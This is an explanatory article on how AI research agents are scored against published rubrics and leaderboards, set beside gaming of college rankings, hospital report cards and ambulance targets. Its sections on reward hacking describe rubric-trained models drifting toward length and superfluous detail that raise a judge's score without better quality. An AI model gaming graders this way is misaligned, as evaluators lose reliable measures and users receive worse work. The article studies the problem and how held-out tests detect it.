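# What happens when research agents are optimized against published quality rubrics

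## How research agents, universities and hospitals are scored

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and many smaller companies sell such systems, mostly under the name "deep research". Nobody can check these reports against an answer key, because two good reports on the same question may have few sentences in common. Researchers therefore grade them against a rubric, a list of what a good report should contain and which faults it should avoid. They publish their rubrics along with leaderboards that rank the agents by score.

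American universities and hospitals have worked under published scoring formulas for decades, and some have gamed them by raising their scores without improving quality. Companies that build research agents face the same temptation, and unlike deans and hospital directors, they can train the agent itself on the score.

### From question to report

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes such an agent formally. At every step the agent holds a research state, which consists of its current plan, the evidence it has gathered and its notes so far. Based on that state, it chooses whether to plan, search, read, analyze or synthesize. Searching and reading bring in outside material, while the other actions produce the agent's own working documents. The agent adds each output to the state and, after the last step, writes the report from what the state contains. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep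 Research* describes the loop more simply, saying that the agent writes queries, reads the results, looks for gaps in its knowledge and searches again. By contrast, an ordinary chatbot with web search typically answers straight from the pages it retrieves.

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepResearch Bench* that the finished report is the main thing anyone can assess, because the agent's reasoning and searching are opaque. Most rubrics therefore cover only the report. If the agent misreads a source, its score drops only if the mistake appears in the report and a criterion covers it.

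### Criteria, weights and the formula

A criterion is one checkable item in a rubric, for example that a report on social media identifies at least five areas of society that social media affects. Each criterion usually has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts, positive for a merit and negative for a fault. A judge decides separately whether the report meets each criterion. The judge can be a person, but the leaderboards use language models because each report has dozens of criteria.

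Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, give the scoring formula:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *m* is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. A fault counts as met if the report contains it. The score is the points for merits minus the points for faults, divided by the total of the positive weights.

For example, a rubric might have three merits worth 5, 3 and 2 points and one fault worth −4. A report's points are divided by the sum of the positive weights, which is 10. A report with the first and third merits scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If it also commits the fault, it scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3. Avoiding the fault earns no points, so an empty report scores 0. A report that only commits the fault scores −0.4.

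Sharma and colleagues also let the judge return a verdict of "partially satisfied", which sets *m* to 0.5. In their example, a report on social media earns 5 points for covering five areas of society, misses 3 points on regulation, and loses 2 of a possible 4 points for partially committing a fault, making blanket claims about mental health without citations. It scores 3 out of 8. Under yes-or-no grading, where half-met counts as not met, the same report loses nothing for the fault and scores 5 out of 8. Yes-or-no grading is therefore stricter on merits and more lenient on faults, but it matches human verdicts better. The model judges' agreement with experts, measured by macro F1 (where 1 is perfect), was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with half marks.

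### The main public rubrics

DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, which PhD holders and senior practitioners wrote across 22 fields. One of its two scores, RACE, measures report quality. For each task, a judge model sets weights for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, and writes weighted criteria for each. It then reads the agent's report alongside a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion. If *T* is the agent's weighted total and *R* is the reference's, the RACE score is *T*/(*T* + *R*), shown as a percentage. A report that the judge rates equal to the reference gets 50. Du and colleagues included the reference because models tended to give all reports high marks when grading them one at a time.

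The original judge was Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, and the references came from the April 2025 version of Google's own research agent. As expected, this agent scored 48.88 at launch, close to the 50 that a report gets for matching its reference. The division also compresses the top of the scale. If the judge gives the reference 7 points out of 10, the highest possible score for a report is 10/(10 + 7), or 58.8. Scores in the high fifties may therefore be much closer to the maximum than they appear.

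The citation score, FACT, uses a model to extract each statement in the report along with the web address cited for it. The model drops duplicates, fetches each page and decides whether it supports the statement. FACT then reports citation accuracy, which is the share of statements that their cited pages support, and the average number of supported citations per task. At launch, Google's agent had more supported citations per report than Perplexity's (111 against 31) but lower accuracy (81 percent against 90 percent). Neither measure counts toward the RACE score or tests whether a cited page is correct.

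According to the project site of *DeepResearch Bench*, RACE scores favored the same report as human experts in 71 percent of paired comparisons, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (68 percent). The tasks, criteria files and grading code can be downloaded from the benchmark's repository page, so a developer can read the criteria for each of the 100 tasks and run the full benchmark before submitting anything.

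*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), the same group's second benchmark, takes its criteria from 132 review articles and reports by human experts. The group turned each article into a research task and had a language model extract candidate criteria from it. They then graded each article against the criteria extracted from it, and had the model start again if the article scored below 90 percent on recall of information or on analysis. Annotators revised the criteria that passed this check, and domain experts then spent over 400 hours revising them further. The benchmark has 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, about 71 per task, and a report's score is the share it passes. In the formula above, every weight is therefore 1.

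Li and colleagues wanted each criterion to contain the answer. For example, the rubric requires a report to attribute labor loss in small cities to a mismatch in job structure, rather than just to give reasons for the loss. A judge who knows nothing about the subject can check this, whereas the vaguer criterion would let a confident wrong reason pass. However, a sound report gets no credit for findings that differ from the source article's. The instructions also forbid the agent to consult that article. For commercial agents this ban is only a line in the prompt, and Li and colleagues concede that it did not fully work, so they withheld points where a report cited the article.

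ResearchRubrics, from the data company Scale AI, has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 per task, with weights from −5 to +5. People wrote all of them. One expert drafted the task and its criteria, another sent them back until satisfied, and a third made final changes. The experts had strong technical backgrounds and skill in designing tasks, and they worked on familiar subjects but were not necessarily specialists in them. The criteria cover what the question explicitly demands, what an informed reader would expect without asking, synthesis of sources, references, clarity and whether the report follows instructions. ResearchRubrics calls criteria with weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, mandatory, though a report that fails one loses only the points. At launch in late 2025, Google's agent led with 67.7 percent, ahead of OpenAI's with 66.4 and Perplexity's with 56.6. Nearly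 half of all failures were on criteria for unstated expectations or synthesis.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, grades answers in medical conversations, most of them far shorter than a research report. *Introducing HealthBench* says that it contains 5,000 conversations and that 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, such as facts to include or jargon to avoid. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, according to OpenAI as quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Li and colleagues cite one criterion, "Briefly describes common causes of muscle weakness in infants", that only a judge with medical knowledge can apply properly. OpenAI also released two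 smaller sets, HealthBench Consensus and HealthBench Hard, which The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes as aids to further testing.

### Where the scores stand

Scores on both versions of DeepResearch Bench have risen well past the launch results. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that their agent DuMate-DeepResearch scored 58.03 on the first and 61.95 on the second, compared with 48.88 and 45.40 for the best agents at launch. The organizers of the first benchmark replaced its judge in May 2026 and rank old and new scores separately, so a RACE score means little without the name of the judge. The data company Mercor runs its own leaderboard for the second benchmark, with slightly fewer tasks and criteria. The highest score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* page was 56.1 percent in August 2026.

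*Dr.Credit* (2026), a September paper on training research agents, still uses the commercial products' scores from the launch of ResearchRubrics for comparison. Under the stricter yes-or-no scoring, Google's agent scored 61.5 and OpenAI's scored 59.7. Tongyi DeepResearch, a smaller open model, scored 37.1 in the same table. The commercial scores are a year old and do not show what current products can do.

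In July 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed HealthBench scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 57.0 on the full set, 33.1 on the Hard set and 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a later version built around clinicians' work. LLM Reference warns that the 60.5, which includes an adjustment for length, is not comparable with the HealthBench scores that Anthropic publishes for its models. In September, OpenAI revised its results for GPT-6 Astra because of a misconfigured evaluation, according to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

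*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives some idea of how recent models do on criteria they have had less time to adapt to. It has 144 tasks and 44,102 criteria, about 300 per task, generated from the links between Wikipedia articles. The best of 16 agents in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with ordinary web search, scored 57.04 percent. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, an older, dedicated research product, scored 49.45 percent. The benchmark measures only how broadly and deeply a report covers its subject, so its percentages are not comparable with those of the other rubrics.

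### How a rubric shapes a product

Training is the most direct way to optimize an agent against a rubric. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the model writes several reports on one question, and a judge scores each from 0 to 4 on every criterion. The weighted average of these scores makes up half of the reward. Format and citation quality make up a fifth each, and use of the search tool makes up a tenth. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make reports like those that earned higher rewards in the batch more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns whatever the judge rewards, whether or not the designers intended it. Because the weights are fixed, a gain of 0.1 on the rubric raises the reward as much as a gain of 0.25 on format.

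Such training needs far more questions than a public benchmark contains, so developers generate criteria by machine. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agent first gathers evidence on each training question, and the criteria are derived from that evidence. A thousand training questions were enough to improve a small model on several tests of search and reasoning. *Dr.Credit* also trains a model on rubrics and then tests it on the public ones, where it beat every open competitor. Developers don't need to train on the leaderboard's own criteria, because what a model learns from satisfying one set of rubrics and judges carries over to others.

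Developers can also use a rubric while the agent runs, without changing the model. In the simplest case, they write the criteria into the agent's instructions, such as covering at least five areas, adding a table and stating the limits of the evidence. DuMate-DeepResearch generates its own quality criteria for each question, writes to meet them and uses them to decide when to stop researching. Yan and colleagues describe this as one of the main parts of the system, which ranked first on both versions of DeepResearch Bench. An agent that correctly guesses what a grader will look for gets most of the benefit of having seen the rubric, and the same checks may also help the user.

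The setup around a model can raise its score considerably. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reproduces the launch results for HealthBench Professional, a benchmark made by OpenAI. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 alone and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product ChatGPT for Clinicians, while physicians' answers scored 43.7. The Decoder left open how much of the 11-point gain came from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

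Finally, a rubric gives the company a target. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, and its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists HealthBench and HealthBench Professional among its measures of progress. OpenAI's physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers, and their comments become further criteria. OpenAI presents these as measurement tools and does not say it trains on them. The scores can still influence the product, however, if managers use them to choose between two versions of a model.

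Companies also use scores to market their agents. Perplexity's chief executive announced an upgrade of its research agent by saying that it led a Google DeepMind leaderboard at 79.5 percent, according to LatestLY's *Perplexity Deep Research Advanced Version Launched, Offers Accuracy and Higher Usage Limits*. At the same time, the company released its own rubric benchmark, *DRACO* (2026), with tasks adapted from its users' requests. Smaller companies compete for first place. The *DeepResearch Bench* news log for spring 2026 lists Cellcog Max in the lead on March 20 with 56.13, Grep Deep Research on April 13 with 56.23 and Xiaoyi DeepResearch on April 16 with 57.00. Updated results for Cellcog Max put it second that same day, at 56.67. One of these changes in the lead came down to a tenth of a point, a difference that no reader of two reports could perceive. Repeated attempts cost little, since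 Li and colleagues put the grading of one task on their benchmark at about 25 cents, or about 33 dollars for all 132.

### Colleges and hospitals

U.S. News & World Report has ranked American colleges since 1983. It uses a yearly questionnaire that the colleges fill in, federal databases, and ratings from college presidents, provosts and admissions deans, who score other institutions from 1 to 5. U.S. News converts each measure to standard deviations from the average college and multiplies it by a published weight. It then adds up the results and rescales them so that the top college scores 100. In recent editions, ratings by other colleges' leaders made up a fifth of the score for national universities, and measures of graduation and retention made up about two fifths. The rest came from spending per student, faculty pay, graduates' debt and several smaller items.

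The college ranking is a rubric with fewer than twenty criteria, which are the same for every institution in a category. Its scores are relative, unlike those in ResearchRubrics. Every research agent could in principle reach 100 percent on ResearchRubrics, but a college that stays the same drops in the ranking when its rivals improve. Applicants and their parents consult the rank, and trustees and alumni raise it with the president, who can see from the weights which figures would change it.

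Hospital report cards must account for some hospitals taking sicker patients. New York State, which began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery around 1990, uses a method that many later report cards follow in some form. A statistical model estimates each patient's risk of death from age, heart function and other illnesses, all recorded by the hospital. The sum of these risks is the hospital's expected number of deaths. The state divides the actual deaths by the expected deaths and multiplies the result by the statewide death rate, so the adjusted rate depends on the recorded illnesses as much as on the deaths. Suppose a hospital operates on 500 patients and 12 die, a raw rate of 2.4 percent. If 15 deaths were expected and the statewide rate is 2 percent, the adjusted rate is 12/15 × 2, or 1.6 percent, which moves the hospital from worse than average to better than average.

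Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, has also combined dozens of hospital measures into a rating of one to five stars since 2016. In the version it introduced in 2021, mortality, safety, readmissions and patients' experience each carry 22 percent of the weight, and timely and effective care carries 12 percent. Patients can look up the ratings, and insurers, referring doctors and hospital boards also read them. Medicare ties payments to some of the underlying measures. Since 2012 it has cut payments, by as much as 3 percent in later years, to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than its model predicts.

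## Gaming and real improvement, and how to tell them apart

A hospital that gains a star, or a research agent that gains five points on a rubric, may or may not have improved.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising a score while leaving the quality behind it unchanged or worse. It does not require intent. A language model in training does not set out to deceive anyone, but it is gaming the rubric if it picks up habits that earn points without improving its reports. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

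Hard work on the measured task is not gaming in itself. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) quotes the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation. Three of them, working more effectively, teaching more and working harder, are what supporters of high-stakes testing want from teachers. Cheating is at the other extreme. Koretz places reallocation, alignment and coaching in between, and whether these are gaming depends on what the score is meant to measure. Extra lessons on fractions are honest effort if the test is meant to measure skill at fractions. But if it is meant to measure mathematics as a whole and the lessons replace geometry, they are gaming, even though nobody has been dishonest, because the score may rise while the pupils get worse at mathematics.

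A score can rise by luck alone. A hospital that performs few operations may happen to have a year without deaths, and a judge model may mark a borderline criterion as met on one run and unmet on the next. A gain from luck tends to disappear when someone measures again, whereas a gaming method keeps working.

Fraud is gaming that uses false data or breaks rules. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography classes answers to the state's basic skills tests in order to improve her own performance rating. Most gaming doesn't require lying, so an audit that looks only for false data will miss it.

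### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law states that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (Goodhart, 2006). The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after the statistical relationships behind central banks' monetary targets broke down early in the decade. The oil shock and other disturbances explained some of the breakdown, but it seemed worst for the quantities that the banks had chosen as targets, according to a first-person account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018). Similarly, among reports by agents that nobody has trained on a rubric, those with more supported citations may also be better in other ways. Goodhart's law predicts that this link will weaken once developers train agents to produce supported citations.

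The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law in the 1970s. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, some police under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes rewarded burglars with lighter sentences for confessing to further burglaries, including some they had probably not committed. This made the statistic less accurate, which is the only damage Goodhart's law covers, and it also made the justice system less accurate.

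Both laws describe tendencies but don't specify when a measure will fail or how badly. The following two models are attempts to work that out.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom asked how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a researcher has ten hours to write a report. The client can measure how much of the subject the report covers, but not how carefully the researcher checked the sources. Coverage and checking are both essential, because a broad report full of errors is useless and so is a single well-checked sentence. In the simplest version, the report's quality is the hours spent on coverage multiplied by the hours spent on checking.

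| Payment | Hours on coverage (measured) | Hours on checking (unmeasured) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Bonus for coverage, some hours shift | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Bonus for coverage, all hours shift | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the researcher moves all their checking time to coverage, the measured result doubles and the quality falls to zero. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, any bonus for coverage, however small, causes this complete shift. They assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and find an hour of either task equally burdensome. Any bonus then makes an hour of coverage worth more to the researcher than an hour of checking. A bigger bonus might persuade the researcher to work twelve hours, but all twelve would go to coverage, so the quality would still be 12 × 0 = 0. Under these assumptions, they prove that the best contract pays a fixed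 fee and no bonus, even if the worker does not mind risk.

They use this result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. Such a bonus would distract the builder from courtesy and careful work, which homeowners cannot put into a contract. Commercial construction is more standardized, so buyers can specify and monitor quality, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

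The conclusion is less extreme when the tasks do not compete hour for hour. If the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

$$\alpha = B_1 - d\,B_2$$

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the client of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *d* is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose an extra hour of coverage is worth $10 and an extra hour of checking is worth $8. If each hour of coverage displaces half an hour of checking, the best bonus is 10 − 4, or $6 an hour. If each hour of coverage instead leads to an extra half hour of checking, the best bonus rises to $14. If each hour of coverage displaces a full hour of checking, and checking is worth $12 an hour, the formula gives −$2, so the client should pay no bonus, even though coverage is valuable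 and the measurement is perfect.

A developer who trains an agent on a rubric has no equivalent of the fixed fee, because the training algorithm needs some reward. But the developer can give the rubric less weight in the reward or stop training earlier.

### When a scoring rule can draw out real effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider people who can raise the same measurements by good or bad means. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. The students can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone.

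If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. But if the test and one other assignment each count for half the grade, and points rise in proportion to hours, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

This works because studying improves both results at once. To match an hour of studying, a student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the total would fall to 48 minutes, and no choice of weights could make studying the best option.

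Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a scoring rule can draw out a given kind of effort if and only if no mix of activities produces measurements at least as good with less total effort. If such a mix exists, changing the weights does not help. Neither does a more complicated formula, as long as better measurements never lower the score and there is always some measurement whose improvement raises it. If no such mix exists, a weighted sum is enough.

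A rubric designer should look for measures that all improve when the work improves, but that tricks can improve only one at a time. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a review site that ranks restaurants by their reviews and their number of visitors. An owner can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food earns better reviews and also attracts more visitors. For a research agent, careful reading should improve both a report's coverage and the accuracy of its citations, while padding can improve only the coverage.

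The proof assumes that the designer knows how much each activity adds to each measurement, and that people always find the best response. But designers of a training rubric do not know in advance which tricks a model will discover or how much effort each will take. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the question to people who only partly know the scoring rule. Even when people know the rule fully, one that rewards the right effort can be difficult to compute.

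### The held-out test

Nobody can list every trick for raising a score, so it is more practical to check results with a held-out measure, which is a measure of the same quality that was not used in the training or the incentive. If the score has risen because quality has risen, the held-out measure should rise too. If it stays flat, there is no evidence of a real gain. If it falls, whatever raised the score probably lowered quality.

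Campbell described a 1970s school program in Texarkana that paid private companies according to how much their pupils' test scores improved. The companies taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Another test of the same skills, with different questions, would have shown how much the pupils had learned.

The held-out measure has to be broad enough to include what the score leaves out, or it will miss the damage in the ten-hour example. Its weaknesses also need to differ from the score's. If two judge models both favor long answers, both will rate a padded report higher. The sample needs to be large enough too, because a handful of cases may show no change even when the model has improved. A measure is no longer held out if developers use it to decide which model to release.

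Many results are mixed. If experts prefer an agent's new reports overall but find them harder to use, training has improved some aspects of quality and harmed others. Comparing each aspect separately is then more informative than calling the whole gain real or false.

### The case for publishing a measure

Publishing a measure can lead people to fix problems they would otherwise ignore. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe an experiment in Wisconsin led by the health researcher Judith Hibbard. A report ranked 24 hospitals by deaths and complications in surgery, in other treatment, and in heart, maternity, and hip and knee care. It showed large differences between hospitals and singled out eight for poor results in maternity care and three in heart care. Hibbard's team published it on a website, put copies in the local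 newspaper and distributed it through libraries and community groups. Managers at a second set of hospitals received a report privately, and those at a third set received none.

The hospitals in the public report tried significantly harder to improve than either of the other sets. Information alone doesn't explain the difference, because the private reports should then have worked equally well. The managers did not expect to lose patients, and later figures showed no shift in market share toward the better hospitals. Managers whose hospitals had poor results acted because they worried about their hospitals' reputations.

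Hibbard's team had proposed that to have this effect, a reporting system must rank providers, reach a wide public, be easy to understand and be followed by later reports that show who has improved. The leaderboards for research agents have all four features, so they should affect developers' behavior strongly, for better or worse. As Bevan and Hamblin describe it, though, the experiment's main finding concerns hospitals' efforts and does not show that fewer patients died.

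National figures from American hospitals show a similar pattern. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) followed 16 measures of care that Medicare and the Joint Commission, an accrediting body, began publishing in 2004. The measures record whether patients received recommended treatment, such as aspirin after a heart attack. Between 2004 and 2008, the average overall score of accredited hospitals rose from 78.0 to 93.3 percent, and that of other hospitals from 73.7 to 86.8. Neither organization set targets, and accreditation did not depend on the scores. Vaccination of pneumonia patients rose from 48.7 to 87.9 percent in accredited hospitals, which probably reflects more than better record-keeping. Advice to stop smoking rose to well above 90 percent, but a brief remark and a note in the record may satisfy that measure. Most of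 the study's authors worked for the Joint Commission, and the study had no comparison group without published scores and did not examine whether patients fared better.

The broadest evidence comes from *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021), a review of 45 studies from 2000 to 2020, 26 of them American. Public reporting had positive effects on efforts to improve quality in 15 of 21 studies, on clinical outcomes in 10 of 19 and on patients' experience in two of three. Of the 16 studies of deaths, six found a reduction, seven found no effect and three had mixed results.

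Prang and colleagues rate the evidence on outcomes as moderate, which in their system means that more than half of the studies found a significant benefit. Only just over half did, 10 of 19. They did not combine the results statistically because the studies differed too much, so a small study counts as much as a large one. Publication affected improvement efforts more often than outcomes, as one would expect if some of the effort never helps patients. But deaths are also harder to influence, and a study needs many patients to detect a change in them.

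In some individual studies, the improvement passes the held-out test. After England published the results of individual colorectal surgeons, deaths within 90 days of major surgery fell from 2.8 to 2.1 percent. There was no sign that the surgeons achieved this by refusing the sickest patients, as some heart surgeons in New York did. The death rate predicted from the patients' condition and their tumors was 2.7 percent both before and after publication. In a randomized trial in Ontario, hospitals with published report cards had 2.5 percentage points fewer deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, although the margin of error ran from 0.1 to 4.9 points. The combined measure of recommended heart attack care barely changed, so the improvement was not in the kind of compliance that a checklist rewards.

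The review also includes results from Cleveland. While the city had a program of hospital report cards, the rate at which pneumonia patients died in hospital fell by 4.8 percentage points. However, deaths after discharge rose by 2.3 points, and deaths within 30 days, wherever they occurred, hardly changed. Among heart attack patients, deaths in hospital fell by 4.1 points and deaths after discharge rose by 3.0 points. Most of the apparent gain did not mean that more patients survived. A hospital can lower its count of deaths in hospital by sending dying patients home or to another facility sooner, but this does not affect the 30-day count. The study had no comparison group, so earlier discharge may have had other causes.

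### Research plans trained on rubrics

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Qwen3-30B, to write research plans, then asked human experts whether the plans had improved. A different model extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria that a good plan for each goal should meet. The model in training was given only the goal. A frozen copy was also given the criteria and judged the plans. For each criterion, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, justifying each choice and avoiding unnecessary cost. A criterion counted as met only if the judge found no violation, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

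In early experiments, the plans became much longer, because a longer plan is likely to cover more criteria and judge models tend to score longer text higher. Goel and colleagues therefore set a 750-word limit and penalized any plan that exceeded it.

For the final evaluation, 25 machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans the model wrote before and after training on 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. Their judgments played no part in training, so they are a good held-out measure. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0 percent of comparisons. Where all three agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the earlier plan for two. The average grade showed a modest but real improvement, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

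| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

The trained model did worse on the last two questions. The guidelines asked for efficient plans and the judge checked for efficiency, but it was bad at recognizing needless complexity. During training, the judge's efficiency ratings rose while those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell. A rubric can therefore fail to reward a quality it lists, which is different from the multitask problem, where effort moves from unmeasured qualities to measured ones.

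Training began to go wrong after about 120 steps, when the judge's overall score kept rising but Claude's score no longer rose with it. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the judge's score. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, so the experts never saw the later plans, and the experts' 70 percent figure applies only to a model whose training stopped before the scores diverged. Claude had also helped select the training criteria, so it is a less independent check than the experts.

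The human comparison covered only machine learning. For medicine and other sciences, Goel and colleagues relied on a panel of three stronger models, whose judgments also showed improvements. When the panel followed the experts' instructions on the machine learning plans, its agreement with the experts was better than chance but weak (0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Such a panel is unreliable for judging a single plan, though it can detect an average gain over many plans.

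### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

Real improvement and gaming can appear in the same records, as they did in the British ambulance services that Bevan and Hamblin studied. England and Wales set their services a target of reaching 75 percent of category A calls (those that might be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes by 2001. From 2002, England also gave each ambulance trust, the local body that runs the service, a public rating of zero to three stars. A trust that missed the target badly got zero stars, which put its chief executive's job at risk. Wales had no such ratings, and when its service missed the target, the government lowered the target to 65 percent and then to 60.

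Only three English trusts met the target in 2000–01. Thirteen met it in 2001–02, the first year the star ratings covered, and 26 of the 31 trusts met it by 2004–05. Wales and Scotland remained below 60 percent. The Welsh service spent more per person than rural services in England and performed worse, so money does not explain its results. English trusts made practical changes to reach the target. In Essex, for example, new managers improved staffing and bought vehicles and equipment.

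Performance that the ratings ignored did not improve. An eight-minute standard for less urgent calls did not count toward the stars, and only one trust met it in any of the five years. The figure for the worst trust fell from 35 to 27 percent.

Some trusts also altered their records. Inspectors plotted the number of calls by response time. This number should decline unevenly, with no jump at any particular minute, but some trusts had a spike just before eight minutes and a gap just after. The inspectors used the number of calls answered between seven and eight minutes to predict how many each trust should have answered between eight and nine, and compared this with the number recorded. They concluded that about a third of trusts had "corrected" late responses to bring them under the eight-minute limit. One service had a spike at every minute, but only because staff had rounded the times they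 entered by hand.

The inspectors estimated that the most extreme corrections added at most 6 percentage points to a trust's result, while performance had improved by as much as 20 points since 1999. Even if a trust with the largest gain had also altered the most records, about 14 points of that gain would remain. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the ratings made ambulances substantially faster.

However, the 6 points cover only altered times. Trusts decided for themselves which calls belonged in category A, and the share they put there varied fivefold. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues moved calls into or out of the category depending on whether an ambulance could arrive in time, but inspectors found firm evidence of this only once. Trusts also started the clock at different points. Some allegedly stationed ambulances in towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes.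 This would change actual response times without falsifying any records, but rural patients would wait longer.

The alterations were hard to stop. A 2006 audit found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. In Wiltshire, which inspectors had already identified as one of the worst offenders, control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

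The government had said that meeting the target for ambulance response times could save up to 1,800 lives a year. Bevan and Hamblin suggest a suitable held-out measure, the share of cardiac arrest patients whose hearts start beating again. If that share did not rise as response times fell, inspectors would have reason to question the reported times. The star ratings never included it, so the records show that ambulances became faster but not how many more patients survived.

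## Reporting false data or data nobody can check

When an English ambulance trust altered the recorded time of a late response, its score rose but its crews reached no patient sooner. Anyone who supplies the figures for their own score can raise it in the same way.

False reporting means knowingly supplying a figure that is wrong under the publisher's definition. An error is a wrong figure that nobody intended. A favorable reading uses one figure the definition permits when another permitted figure would look worse. For example, if a ranking asks how many teachers a college has and does not mention retired professors who give one lecture a year, the college can count them without lying.

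Comparing a figure with an independent record can show that the figure is wrong, but rarely why. If the errors consistently favor the institution that reported them, they may be deliberate, since honest errors should sometimes hurt it. Proving intent usually takes documents or a witness.

### Columbia's figures

In the 2022 U.S. News ranking, Columbia University shared second place with Harvard and MIT, up from 18th in 1988. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, checked the university's figures against other records and published the results as *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022).

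| Measure | Weight in ranking | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure | Records he used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | Part of 8% | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% | Online class directory |
| Classes with 50 or more students | Part of 8% | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% | Online class directory |
| Full-time faculty with a doctorate or other terminal degree | 3% | 100% | At most 96% | College bulletin |
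| Faculty who work full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% | Columbia's report to the government |
| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | 8–11 | Enrollment and faculty counts |

The class directory gives the size of every class but not whether any undergraduates attend, and U.S. News counts only classes with at least one undergraduate. Thaddeus therefore calculated the share of small classes twice, with and without 939 upper-level classes that undergraduates might have taken. Even if undergraduates had taken every small class of the 939 and none of the large ones, the share would have reached only about 70 percent.

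The gap in full-time faculty came almost entirely from the count of part-time teachers outside medicine. Columbia reported 173 to U.S. News and 1,662 to the government. U.S. News leaves out a few groups, such as replacements for professors on sabbatical, but they seem too small to explain the difference.

Every discrepancy favored Columbia, which makes random error unlikely. The pattern does not prove deceit, because staff may recheck a disappointing figure and accept a flattering one.

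Other figures were harder to classify. Columbia left graduate students out of its student-faculty ratio, contrary to the guidelines, but all the other universities in the top ten apparently did the same. Columbia also told the government it spent $3.1 billion on instruction, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements for the same year show about $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration and $1.2 billion for patient care, a category missing from the government report. Thaddeus concedes that the two documents may follow different accounting rules.

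Columbia's graduation rate of 96 percent was correct under U.S. News's rule, which leaves out transfer students. They made up over 30 percent of Columbia's new undergraduates in 2020. Including them would have lowered the rate to 92 percent and moved Columbia from 6th to 26th on that measure. An audit would have found nothing wrong, because the rate followed U.S. News's rule.

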